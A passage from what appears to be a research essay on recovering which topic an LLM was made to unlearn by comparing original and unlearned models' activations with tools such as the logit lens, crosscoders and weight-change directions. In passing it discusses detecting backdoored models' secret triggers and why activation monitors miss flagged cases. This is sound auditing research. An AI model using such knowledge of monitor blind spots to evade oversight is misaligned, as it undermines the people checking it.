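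Another of their experiments fits the overfitting account. They fine-tuned models while deleting from the middle-layer activations any component in the space spanned by the five averaged differences. This should have removed the trace if it depended on those particular directions, but the trace shrank only modestly and remained substantial in all three models. Perhaps the training rewards any constant signal of the topic, and that signal can form along another direction.

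### What the forget losses reward

Gradient ascent is the easiest case to connect to fine-tuning. *Confess What You Know* (2026) writes one step of it, for weights θ, learning rate η and prediction loss $L_F$ on the forget set, as

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta).$$

A step of gradient ascent on the forget set is the same as a step of ordinary fine-tuning on it, except that the gradient is added to the weights instead of subtracted. For a small step, the change in a model's activations is roughly proportional to the change in its weights. One step of gradient ascent should therefore shift activations on web text by about as much as one step of fine-tuning, in the opposite direction. The same reasoning applies to the first step of NPO, which has the same gradient as the first step of gradient ascent because NPO's weighting factor W starts at 1.

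It is less clear whether a first step produces an offset at all. In a discussion under an earlier online version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, one of its authors expected, without a measurement, that the gradient on the first batch would already promote the offset. If so, the first step of gradient ascent on virology texts would produce a virology offset with its sign reversed.

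A forget set contains things the model already knows, which complicates the comparison. The gradient for a word's score is the difference between the probability the model gives the word and how often the word occurs. If the model already predicts "virus" exactly as often as it appears in the forget set, the first update doesn't push that word's score up or down. The cake-baking models, by contrast, were learning from documents full of new claims. The push is probably strongest near the start of a forget-set document, where the preceding words haven't yet revealed the subject and the model underestimates the topic words.

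*Confess What You Know* also uses its one-step analysis only to predict the sign and relative size of effects, and doesn't extend it to a whole training run. After many steps, gradient ascent can make a model behave strangely, including producing the gibberish described earlier. NPO slows down before that point, so its offset, if it has one, should be smaller and less erratic.

One measurement does show a reversal. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) ran held-out prompts under two contrasting conditions and took the direction in activation space that separates the conditions in the original model. It then measured how far activations under one condition lie along that direction, before and after unlearning. At layer 56, the average went from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1, so the activation difference had a component of about −340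 along the original direction in both models. Unlearning moved the average past zero, to nearly the same distance on the other side in QwQ and about 60% of the distance in R1.

A forget loss with no natural stopping point might produce this reversal. But the prompts tested the behaviour itself, and nobody measured the same projection on unrelated text. The unlearning also targeted a behaviour rather than a body of facts. The result shows that unlearning can reverse a direction, but it doesn't show whether the reversal becomes a constant offset.

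Testing on the invented author biographies raises a separate problem. No model could have learned them in pretraining, so researchers first fine-tune a model on them and then make it unlearn some. That narrow fine-tuning may leave its own offset in the activations. If unlearning partly undoes this offset, the difference between the two models will contain a reversed copy of it. Reading the topic successfully from such a pair would therefore be weak evidence that the method works on a model that learned virology in pretraining.

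RMU works differently, because it sets a target for the activations. On a forget-set text $x$, its forget loss is zero when the difference equals $cu - h^{\text{original}}(x)$. Averaged over the forget set, this is

$$cu - \mu_F,$$

where $\mu_F$ is the original model's average activation on the forget set. Only the term $-\mu_F$ carries information about the topic, with its sign reversed, and the larger $c$ is, the more the random vector $u$ dominates. So RMU's forget loss does reward an offset, mostly in a direction that has nothing to do with the subject. CUT would be a better candidate for the lens, since its target depends on the topic.

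### The data-mixing experiment

If the offset comes from training only on text about cake, adding other text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this with the same three small models and three false subjects, keeping the 40,000 documents and adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. They measured how well each model had learned the false facts by averaging its scores on three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a comparison between a true and a false account.

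Adding web text weakened the trace considerably, even at the smallest ratio, 1:0.1. In the Llama model the trace fell to the level of the comparisons, though the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 and Gemma the trace declined more gradually as the share of web text grew, and belief in the false facts fell less. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 at every ratio. At 1:1, no investigator agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 in any setting. At 1:2, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered text.

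Minder and colleagues also repeated the causal test on the models trained with the 1:2 mixture. Removing the offset did about half as much damage on the fine-tuning documents as before, and it did slight damage on web text, where it had previously helped. They suggest that the offset in these models partly reflects web text, since the models trained on so much of it.

Mixing was less effective for the models that had learned harmful advice. When Minder and colleagues retrained these with unrelated chat data added, the trace weakened but stayed readable. An agent with the lens still outscored one with 50 queries and no lens. The models also remained misaligned, so a weaker trace doesn't always mean less was learned. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires a good test model to show its behaviour without carrying obvious signals in its activations on general prompts.

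Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, got a more mixed result. They trained small models to believe false baking facts, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. They adjusted the training so that the models in each group showed the behaviour about equally often. They read the activations mainly with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, many scores were too close to noise to use, and the rest leaned moderately towards lower readability after mixing.

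Matching the strength of the behaviour matters here because part of the drop that Minder and colleagues found may come from models having learned less, most obviously Llama. Weaker learning can't easily explain the whole drop, since Qwen3 and Gemma kept most of their false beliefs. The two groups also used different readouts and mostly different behaviours. On this evidence, it is safer to say that mixing often weakens the trace than that it removes it.

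### Retain terms that match outputs

A retain term that rewards predicting ordinary text is equivalent to mixed-in data, since both add a prediction loss on text outside the topic. The mixing experiment therefore seems to suggest that a retain term would remove most of the offset from an unlearned model. However, that experiment used models trained to produce more of a topic, and suppressing a topic raises the loss on ordinary text much less.

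An invented example illustrates this. Suppose a topic word has probability 0.2 at a typical point in the forget set and 0.001 elsewhere, and that the original model predicts both correctly. Training then changes the word's score (its logit, the number that softmax turns into a probability) by the same amount $s$ on all text. Where the word's original probability is $p$, the expected loss rises by

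$$\ln\big(1 - p + p\,e^{s}\big) - p\,s,$$

measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. This is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed predictions, so the figures apply equally to retain terms that use that measure.

| Change in the word's score | Rise in loss on forget text | Rise in loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 2 | 0.210 | 0.0011 |
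| Raised by 2 | 0.423 | 0.0044 |
| Lowered by 5 | 0.779 | 0.0040 |
| Raised by 5 | 2.417 | 0.133 |

Lowering a word's score by 2 increases the loss on other text a quarter as much as raising it by 2. For a change of 5, the ratio is about one thirty-third. This is because a model that keeps inserting "virus" into gardening columns makes a mistake at every token, while a model that can no longer produce the word makes a mistake only when the word occurs, which is rare. Training on web text may therefore work well for correcting an offset toward cake but poorly for correcting one that suppresses virology.

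In the example, gradient ascent alone could make the offset positive or negative, because raising and lowering the word's score both increase the loss on the forget set. Raising it increases that loss more, but the retain term favours lowering it. For a change of 5, lowering the score adds about 194 nats of forget loss for every nat of loss elsewhere, while raising it adds about 18.

A retain term might even make the topic easier to read. Gradient ascent alone penalises every word in the forget set, including "the" and "of". If a common word has probability 0.05 everywhere, lowering its score by 2 raises the loss by 0.056 on both the forget set and the retain set, so with equal weights the two changes cancel. Suppressing a word still helps if it is common in the forget set and rare outside it, and such words are mostly topic words.

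Whether the result carries over depends heavily on the text in the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines general text with material close to the forget set, such as harmless academic writing when the forget set is hazardous biology. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also picks retain text from the same domain. If the topic word has probability 0.1 in such text, lowering its score by 2 raises the retain loss there by 0.110, almost a hundred times the increase on general text. Retain text this close to the topic would therefore protect the vocabulary of the broad field, and any remaining offset would have to come from more specialised terms. That could make the field harder to name, though any terms that did appear would be more specific.

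This shows only that an output-matching retain term may put little pressure on a suppressive offset, not that training creates one. A real model can learn to suppress virology only on texts about virology, which adds no penalty on other texts, and an offset in the middle layers affects thousands of words at once. A large enough weight λ also makes even small penalties matter. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin found that the lens can fail when training penalises departures from the original model. The same may happen here, although their models had also gained something rather than lost it.

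### Retain terms that match activations

RMU's retain term penalises the squared length of the activation difference on retain-set text. Split that difference into its average over the retain set, $b$, and a remainder $v(x)$ that averages to zero. The penalty then splits too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|\delta(x)\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|v(x)\|^2.$$

The first part is the squared length of the constant offset, so RMU penalises the offset directly, whatever its direction and however rarely the topic words occur in the retain set. An output-matching term penalises suppression of those words only weakly when they are rare in that set.

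How small the offset becomes depends on the weight α. If the model could only add the same vector to every activation, the two parts of RMU's loss would balance at

$$b = \frac{cu - \mu_F}{1 + \alpha},$$

so with α = 100 the offset would be about 1% of what the forget loss asks for. A real model can do better by changing its activations on forget-set text alone, which would push the offset closer to zero. The lens might still pick up a tiny offset, because it rescales the averaged difference before reading it. What it picked up would probably be dominated by the random vector.

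A retain set of Wikipedia articles resembles the web text that the lens uses, so the penalty should carry over to that text reasonably well. It might carry over less well to the first few tokens, which the lens reads, because activations there can have unusual norms.

### Reading an offset that points away from the topic

With the logit lens, reversing the sign of the averaged difference reverses the ranking of tokens in models whose final normalisation only rescales the vector. In the earlier example with three tokens, "cake" scored highest and "bridge" lowest, so the reversed readout would be "bridge". A suppressed topic would appear at the bottom of the original list, so someone who looked only at the top would miss it.

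Patchscope needs a separate run for the negated vector, because negating the input to the later layers doesn't simply negate their output. The natural choice is to insert $-\lambda\bar\delta$ into the original model, which still has the knowledge, because the unlearned model may have lost the ability to turn the vector into topic words.

The same applies to steering. Adding $-\alpha\bar\delta$ to the original model's activations should push it further towards whatever unlearning suppressed. In the online discussion of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an author reported that steering the original model with a cake offset worked about as well as steering the fine-tuned model in early experiments. The original model wrote scientific-sounding documents about cake baking, but without the false tips, which it had never been trained on. In an unlearned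 pair, the original model still has the detailed knowledge, so steering it might reveal more of the topic.

A person who doesn't know the unlearning method would have to try both signs, whereas the attack on image generators by Deng and colleagues doesn't require knowing the erasure algorithm. Trying both signs takes little compute, but it gives the tools twice as many chances to produce a list that happens to look like a topic, and the Patchscope procedure already picks the most coherent of 30 lists. This makes it more important to compare the results with readouts from unrelated vectors.

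Even a clear offset might not reveal the topic. After NPO unlearning on the author biographies, the model gave wrong answers in the same sentence patterns as the right ones. Such a model still writes about authors, birthplaces and prizes, with only the details changed. There is no obvious reason why unlearning would suppress the vocabulary of biography, so a reversed readout might contain scattered names or nothing recognisable.

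The choice of layer could also matter, because the lens normally reads the middle layer, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers. But high cosine similarity doesn't rule out an offset. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995.

### The nearest evidence and the missing experiment

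*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs deleted text from an original model and its unlearned version. After unlearning with NPO on data from the MUSE benchmark, the attack recovered about 51% of the samples exactly in the white-box setting, where the attacker can inspect the models' internals, and 27.5% in the black-box setting. When the developer retrained the model without the samples, the figure was 5%. *TRACE* takes this to mean that targeted updates leave stronger traces than retraining does. But reconstructing individual samples is a different task from reading a constant offset, and the result doesn't show that the information is present in activations on unrelated text.

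Findings by Szablewski and colleagues are a reason for caution about any prediction. Some of their models were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), the kind of preference training NPO borrows from. When they mixed DPO examples of a behaviour into a model's normal post-training data, the resulting model was usually among the hardest to read. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained ones. The broader data may explain part of that gap. The training methods that gave the most readable models for one behaviour also often didn't do so for another behaviour or another original model. If readability varies this much between ways of adding the same behaviour, results from adding behaviours are weak evidence about what happens when training removes knowledge.

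Testing the lens directly would take few resources, since it needs only 10,000 short pieces of text and two models. A useful experiment would unlearn the same topic with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, each with no retain term, with general retain text and with neighbouring text, and read the averaged difference with both signs. It would also need a comparison model that unlearned a different topic and another that trained on the retain set alone for the same number of steps. If the reversed readout named virology only for the models that had unlearned virology, the argument from fine-tuning would hold for that unlearning method. If the words also appeared after training on the retain set alone, they could not be attributed to forgetting.

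## What the difference says and where it appears

The activation difference lens reduces the differences on thousands of texts to a few averages and translates those into words. Someone with both models can also examine the differences one text at a time, by running a large and varied collection of text through both, measuring the length of the activation difference at every token, and reading the passages where it is greatest. Below, "content" means what the direction of a difference encodes, and "location" means the set of texts on which the difference is large. Either can identify the forgotten topic when the other doesn't.

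RMU is the clearest example, because its random vector has nothing to do with the topic.

### RMU's junk directions

In 2024, two researchers compared the original Zephyr-7B with the version that Li and colleagues had unlearned using RMU. They ran a few prompts about hazardous biology and computer security through both models and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations began to differ greatly at layer 8, where the unlearned model's activation vectors also became much longer. This is expected, because Li and colleagues had applied RMU's loss to the vectors that enter layer 8.

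In the two researchers' account, the unlearned model adds a large random vector, which they called "junk", to the residual stream only when the text is hazardous. The later layers can't use the result, so the model writes gibberish. There were two junk directions, one for biology and one for security.

Neither direction should translate into anything meaningful. The difference that RMU aims for includes a sign-reversed copy of the original activation, which is partly about virology, but this copy may contribute little. For example, if the random vector has length 100, the original activation has length 10, and the two are at right angles, the difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the random vector and only −0.1 with the original activation. The logit lens would still produce a list of words, because it ranks the vocabulary for any vector. The newer tool from Blasi Núñez and colleagues,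 which describes differences in sentences, would presumably still produce sentences. Either output would mostly depend on which random vector the developer drew.

The location of the difference is much more informative, because the prompts that trigger the junk are about viruses and software exploits. Even the meaningless directions help a little. Zephyr-7B's stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and two random directions in a stream that wide typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, so they are easy to tell apart. Someone could sort the affected passages into two groups by the direction of the difference, without understanding either direction, and find biology in one group and security in the other.

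The two researchers chose their prompts knowing what the model had unlearned. They showed that the difference is large on that topic, which would let someone test a candidate topic, but not that a person who knew nothing about the forget set would come across such prompts. Later tests found that one direction explains much of the change for some unlearning methods and little for others, so RMU's simple pattern doesn't hold for all of them.

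The layer where the difference appears also varies. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way through Zephyr-7B, whereas *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that activations stayed close for the first two-thirds of the layers. Someone who doesn't know the unlearning method would have to check many layers to avoid missing the difference.

### Why location can survive when content doesn't

A short derivation by Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, helps to explain why a random vector can still appear on the right texts. Take one weight matrix $M$ and a single training text, whose vector on arriving at that matrix is $v$. At each step of gradient descent, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to the matrix itself is then $g_t v^\top$, so after $T$ steps with learning rate η the matrix has changed by

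$$\Delta M = -\eta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)v^\top.$$

Now run a new text through the altered model. If its vector at that matrix is $a$, the output changes by

$$\Delta M\,a = -\eta\,(v \cdot a)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t.$$

This change points in the direction of the sum of the $g_t$, which the loss determines. Its size depends on $v \cdot a$, which measures how much the model's activations on the new text resemble those on the training text. With RMU, the loss makes the $g_t$ point largely towards a random vector, but the training text is still about virology, so other virology texts get the largest change.

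Real unlearning is more complicated because a forget set contains many texts, the retain set contributes its own gradients, and developers usually use more elaborate optimisers than plain gradient descent. The activations of all texts may also share a large component. If so, $v \cdot a$ is never close to zero and the change affects every text to some degree, which can also produce a constant offset. A retain term works against this effect.

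RMU fits the derivation fairly well because its training code adjusts only the output weights of feed-forward neurons. The researchers who found the junk directions suspected that neurons that used to respond to hazardous text still do, but now add junk. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

### Averages and extremes

An invented example shows how much depends on whether someone averages the differences or ranks them. Suppose unlearning adds a vector of length 100 on 0.1% of the tokens in a corpus, all of them in virology texts, and changes nothing elsewhere. The average difference over the corpus has length

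$$0.001 \times 100 = 0.1.$$

If the method was RMU, the direction of the average difference is also meaningless, so translating it won't reveal the forgotten topic. But the 1,000 largest differences in a million tokens are all in virology texts, and a person who reads those passages will see the topic immediately.

The lens rescales vectors before reading them, so an average difference of length 0.1 could still be readable if its direction were meaningful and activations on other text did not change. The main problem is that, in practice, they do change. If training also adds an unrelated constant offset of length 1 to every token, the topic contributes 0.1 to the average and the offset contributes 1. Ranking by length still works, because a difference of about 100 is easy to tell from one of about 1.

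The lens also reads only the first five tokens of each text, where the topic is often not yet clear, so a difference that depends on the model recognising virology would usually start later.

Ranking tokens by how much their activations differ also has problems. The most affected tokens in a virology paper may include "the" and "of", since a token's activation also depends on the preceding words, so someone has to read whole passages. If each paper contributes 500 tokens to the top 1,000, those tokens come from only two papers, which may share an author or a laboratory technique as well as a subject. A larger corpus or a limit on tokens from each text would help.

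In this example, a corpus without any virology doesn't reveal the forgotten topic, because every difference is zero. With real models, the passages would still have a ranking, and the top ones might have something in common by chance. It would therefore be worth checking whether the largest differences stand out from the rest before interpreting them.

Length can be a poor guide for other reasons. A ranking by length could fill up with the first few tokens of each text, whose activations are often unusually long. Zhong and Raghunathan used the size of the difference to detect triggered prompts in five backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret phrase. At a 2% false alarm rate, the detector caught 97% and 96% of the triggered prompts on two models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% on the others. These models had gained a behaviour rather than lost knowledge,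 but there is no obvious reason to expect length alone to be more reliable after unlearning.

### Methods whose differences have readable content

Other unlearning methods move activations towards or away from something meaningful. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, train a model to treat forget-set questions like questions it can't answer. They first collect reference prompts that the original model declines. These are either harmful requests or questions about made-up things, such as the capital of a country whose name is a string of symbols. Then they compute

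$$r = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_F,$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average activation on the reference prompts and $\mu_F$ its average on the forget set. Training one weight matrix moves activations on the forget set by $r$ and holds those on the retain set in place. In their example, the model had learned invented contracts between companies and then unlearned some of them. Asked for a contract's date, it replies that it can't determine the date and correctly repeats the names of the companies.

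LUNAR's $r$ has the same form as RMU's average target, $cu - \mu_F$, but with a real average activation in place of the random vector. That activation isn't so much larger than the forget set's average that it hides it, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common. Reading $r$ should suggest an inability to answer, and reading $-r$ should suggest whatever distinguishes the forgotten questions from the reference prompts, which may well include the topic.

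The choice of reference prompts could mislead an investigator, though. If the prompts were harmful requests, the forward reading might contain words about danger or crime, and the investigator could conclude that the model had unlearned something dangerous when it had only unlearned contracts. These are predictions, because Shen and colleagues designed $r$ to change behaviour rather than to reveal topics.

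The content should be clearest with CRISP, a method from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites one model's activation as a combination of a few active features from a long list. The researchers select features that are active much more often, and more strongly, on the target text than on harmless text from the same field. They then train the model to reduce those features on the target text and keep its activations on the harmless text close to the original. If $a_i$ is the original strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the activation, fully suppressing the selected features would produce a difference of about

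$$\delta \approx -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} a_i\,d_i.$$

Reversing the sign of the difference should give the topic. For hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B, one selected feature most promotes the tokens "virus", "viral", "viruses", "Virus" and "Vir". A selected feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes "infection" and "virus".

The automatic labels for features can still be wrong. Two of the selected features in Gemma were labeled as being about flowers and financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flower" feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. The labels alone would mislead an investigator, who would have to read the texts that activate the features to find the connection.

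CRISP's difference should also appear in only a fairly small set of texts. Llama's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, but its accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. On a gardening column, the selected features are probably inactive, so there is little for CRISP to suppress and little for the lens to translate. It would make more sense to find the texts with the largest differences, average over only those, and translate the result. In the dilution example, this raises the length of the average from 0.1 to 100. It would help with CRISP and LUNAR but not with RMU, whose average would still be junk.

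### A difference in familiarity

Gradient ascent on a single person may leave a readable difference that nevertheless omits the person's name. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, study this with recognition latents, which are sparse-autoencoder features that indicate whether a model knows the person or thing being mentioned. To find them, the researchers feed a model the names of known entities, such as Harry Potter, and invented names, such as Jaime Vasquez. For each latent $j$ they compute

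$$s_j = r_j^{\text{known}} - r_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $r$ is the share of names on which the latent is active. Latents with high scores are "known" latents and those with low scores are "unknown" latents.

Researchers used 20 real people as unlearning targets in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gradient ascent weakened the known latents somewhat but didn't strengthen the unknown ones. The researchers also projected the activation at the last token of each name onto the vocabulary, much like the logit lens, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens came from passages about that person. Gradient ascent barely changed the count, even though they had generally trained until the model answered no questions about the person correctly.

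Subtracting the two models' activations cancels anything that unlearning leaves unchanged. If the words associated with a novelist are equally prominent before and after unlearning, the difference contains little about novels or horror. It would mostly contain a drop in familiarity, which might translate as "someone well known" for any of the 20 people. Some detail could still be in the difference, because the count of related tokens is only a rough measure of what an activation encodes. But the token list at the person's own name seems a poor place to look for that detail, even though it is the most obvious one.

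Yamashita and colleagues made these measurements after heavy unlearning, but in their main experiment they stopped training before performance on other people fell by more than 10%. With that limit, gradient ascent on sentences about the targets lowered Llama's accuracy on the forgotten facts only from 81.1% to 69.1%. A developer who wanted to keep the model useful might stop at a similar point, so the difference in a released model could be even smaller.

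### Searching ordinary conversations

Zhong and Raghunathan come closest to reading a topic from its location without choosing the topic beforehand. They start from the two weight matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and split the change in each matrix into parts ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^\top.$$

Each part adds the direction $p_i$ to the stream in proportion to how well the input matches $q_i$. So $p_i$ is the content of the change, and $q_i$ determines its location, meaning which inputs trigger it. The method keeps the 20 largest $p_i$ from each matrix, then runs ordinary conversations through the unlearned model and finds those whose activations point most strongly along or against each direction. This has the same aim as ranking activation differences, but it uses activations only from the unlearned model.

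Zhong and Raghunathan used a mixture of real user chats and model-written dialogues, without selecting any for the erased subjects. One of their models was a Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on obfuscated facts to make it forget Harry Potter. Many of its most extreme conversations were about Harry Potter. The most extreme conversations for Zephyr with RMU also included erased content, to which the model responded with nonsense. Zhong and Raghunathan knew what to expect when they read these conversations, so this was not a blind test of whether the erased subject could be named, but the search did not depend on that knowledge.

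They also tested a monitor for questions about erased content. They removed conversations about the erased topic from a dataset, recorded the normal range of activations along each direction on the remaining conversations, and flagged anything outside that range.

| Model | Questions about erased content flagged | False alarms on ordinary dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
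| Zephyr with RMU | 36% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a method related to RMU for harmful requests | 95% | 0.9% |

The low figure for RMU is surprising, given its large junk vector. One possible reason is that the normal range extends to the most extreme value in the whole collection. If a few ordinary biology dialogues also trigger the junk vector, the range becomes so wide that most hazardous questions fall inside it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest a similar cause for a backdoored model whose trigger phrases included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in ordinary chats. With rarer phrases, the share of triggered prompts they caught rose from 27% to 53%.

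If that explains the RMU result, it would matter less to someone trying to name the topic, because a biology dialogue that widens the range causes problems for a monitor but is the sort of text that person wants to read.

Flags alone would be a poor way to find a topic. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 about Harry Potter. At the rates in the table, the monitor would flag about 910 of these and nearly 18,000 others, so only one in twenty flagged conversations would be on the topic. Reading only the most extreme conversations avoids much of this problem, provided that conversations on the topic are among them.

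An investigator also has a lot to read. With 40 directions per layer, a 7-billion-parameter model has over a thousand, each with a high and a low end. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to three widely used chat models, they had GPT-5.1 summarise the extreme conversations for each direction in at most ten words. Many of the summaries were not very helpful; for Qwen 2.5 7B, two-thirds contained the word "multilingual". The investigator would still have to decide which list of conversations was about the forgotten topic.

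### People and books that few texts mention

Harry Potter is an easy topic to detect because people discuss the books so often. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that their method can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations they run. Suppose a person's name appears in one text out of every 10 million. A collection of 50,000 texts has about a 0.5% chance of including the name, and a collection of a million has about a 10% chance. A collection needs around 30 million texts to have a 95% chance of including the name at least once.

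A single text might not be enough to identify the forgotten topic. An article about a little-known chemist also mentions a university, a town and a field of research, so a large difference could relate to any of them. Automatic summaries can also miss the topic because they describe what most of the texts have in common. In one of Zhong and Raghunathan's lists, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The ten-word summary didn't mention politics because the other eight were about programming, Japanese and other unrelated subjects.

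A book should generally be easier to find than an equally famous person, since its characters, places and plots could all trigger the difference. The hardest target to find is a private individual who asked a company to delete their data, because public text may not mention them. The invented authors in unlearning tests are just as hard to find in ordinary text. For such targets, an empty result is not evidence that nothing was unlearned.

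Someone could instead run a list of names through both models, which gives an obscure person the same weight as a famous one. This is technically simple, since Yamashita and colleagues measured activations on names alone, without any surrounding text. But it only tests candidates, so the list must include the right name, and the difference on that name must stand out. Gradient ascent might well make the model treat other people as less familiar too, and Yamashita and colleagues' measurements after unlearning cover only the people they targeted.

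### Damage to related subjects

The opposite problem arises when too many texts have a large difference. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They took 584 topics from Li and colleagues' questions about hazardous biology, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest articles include "Anthrax weaponization" and "Bacillus anthracis", and slightly more distant ones concern ricin letters and a bombing in France.

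All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct lowered accuracy most near the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered as the distance grew. The exceptions included GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering. Both caused steep drops at every distance. The curves for RMU and one other method looked nearly the same across the model families compared, so how far the accuracy loss spreads seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model.

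If activation differences follow the same pattern, most methods would produce the largest differences on the target topic and gradually smaller ones on related subjects. With GradDiff or TAR, large differences might appear on almost any factual text, so their location would reveal little about the forgotten topic. Activation differences may not follow this pattern, however, because Rinberg and colleagues measured only answers, and a model can still choose the right option when its activations have changed considerably.

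A gradual ranking can also mislead an investigator who counts how often each subject appears near the top. Suppose a corpus has 100 tokens about anthrax with differences of length 100, and 10,000 about influenza with differences of length 30. The top 100 tokens are all about anthrax, but 90% of the top 1,000 are about influenza, so counting those would point to influenza. Comparing the average difference for each subject would point to anthrax, but the investigator would first need to group the texts by subject, and a rare subject might not get its own group. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups by feature instead, using a crosscoder on RMU models to find damaged subjects.

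Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much worse on the original hazardous questions than on the new questions about closely related articles. They suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If so, an outsider who has only ordinary writing about a topic might see a smaller difference than someone with text that resembles the forget set. The gap may also exist because the new questions are easier to guess. Human participants who had not seen the relevant facts answered 46–48% of such questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

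For RMU, the list would probably identify the field better than it identifies the forget set. The models that Li and colleagues unlearned also got worse at ordinary virology, so harmless virology texts probably trigger the junk as well. An investigator who read the list could reasonably answer "virology", but would have trouble working out which parts of the field the developer considered dangerous.

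## Finding lost features with crosscoders

After ranking texts by the size of their activation differences, a researcher still has to work out what the top texts have in common, and a crosscoder helps with this. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, called latents, and shows how strongly each latent is present in each model. If unlearning removed virology, the latents that respond to virology texts should be weaker in the unlearned model, and the texts that trigger them should reveal the topic.

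Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They thought it looked promising for comparing models but warned that it produced many features they didn't understand. Later studies traced some of the confusing features to how researchers had trained the crosscoders.

### One strength, two decoder vectors

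For each token, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models and computes a single strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{orig}}\cdot h^{\text{orig}}(x) + e_j^{\text{unl}}\cdot h^{\text{unl}}(x) + t_j\big).$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the number $t_j$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths, using a different decoder vector for each model:

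$$\hat h^{\text{orig}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{orig}} + b^{\text{orig}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{unl}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{unl}} + b^{\text{unl}}.$$

Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the real ones while allowing only a few latents to be active on each token.

In the first invented example above, the token "virus" had the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) in the original model and (0.5, −1.0, 3.5) in the unlearned one. With both constants $b$ at zero, a crosscoder might rebuild the two activations from three latents:

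| Latent | Strength | Decoder vector, original | Decoder vector, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific writing | 2 | (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) |
| Viruses | 3 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Junk | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Multiplying each vector by its latent's strength and adding the results gives both activations exactly. In the activation difference, (−1.5, 0, 3.0), the loss of the original model's virus feature accounts for the −1.5, and a vector like the one RMU adds accounts for the 3.0.

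The latents of a real crosscoder have no names, so an investigator labels one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. Labeling the junk latent could be just as useful as labeling the virus latent, because both activate most strongly on texts about viruses.

Subtracting one rebuilt activation from the other gives

$$\hat\delta(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\big(d_j^{\text{unl}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\big) + \big(b^{\text{unl}} - b^{\text{orig}}\big).$$

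The last term is the same for every text, so it can absorb a constant offset. If unlearning left a readable offset on all text, as narrow fine-tuning does, the offset might not show up as a latent. The activation difference lens is better suited to reading that offset, while a crosscoder is better suited to finding differences that depend on the text.

### Sorting latents by model

The lengths of the two decoder vectors give a quick way to sort the latents. A common measure is

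$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{unl}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{unl}}\|},$$

which is 0 for a latent that exists only in the original model, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both, and 1 for one that exists only in the unlearned model. In the example, the virus latent has a value of 0 and the junk latent a value of 1.

Unlearning often weakens a feature without removing it. For example, a latent that keeps a third of its original strength has a value of 0.25. So it makes sense to read the descriptions of all latents clearly below 0.5, not just those near 0. The descriptions of latents near 1 are also worth reading, in case the developer used a method like RMU.

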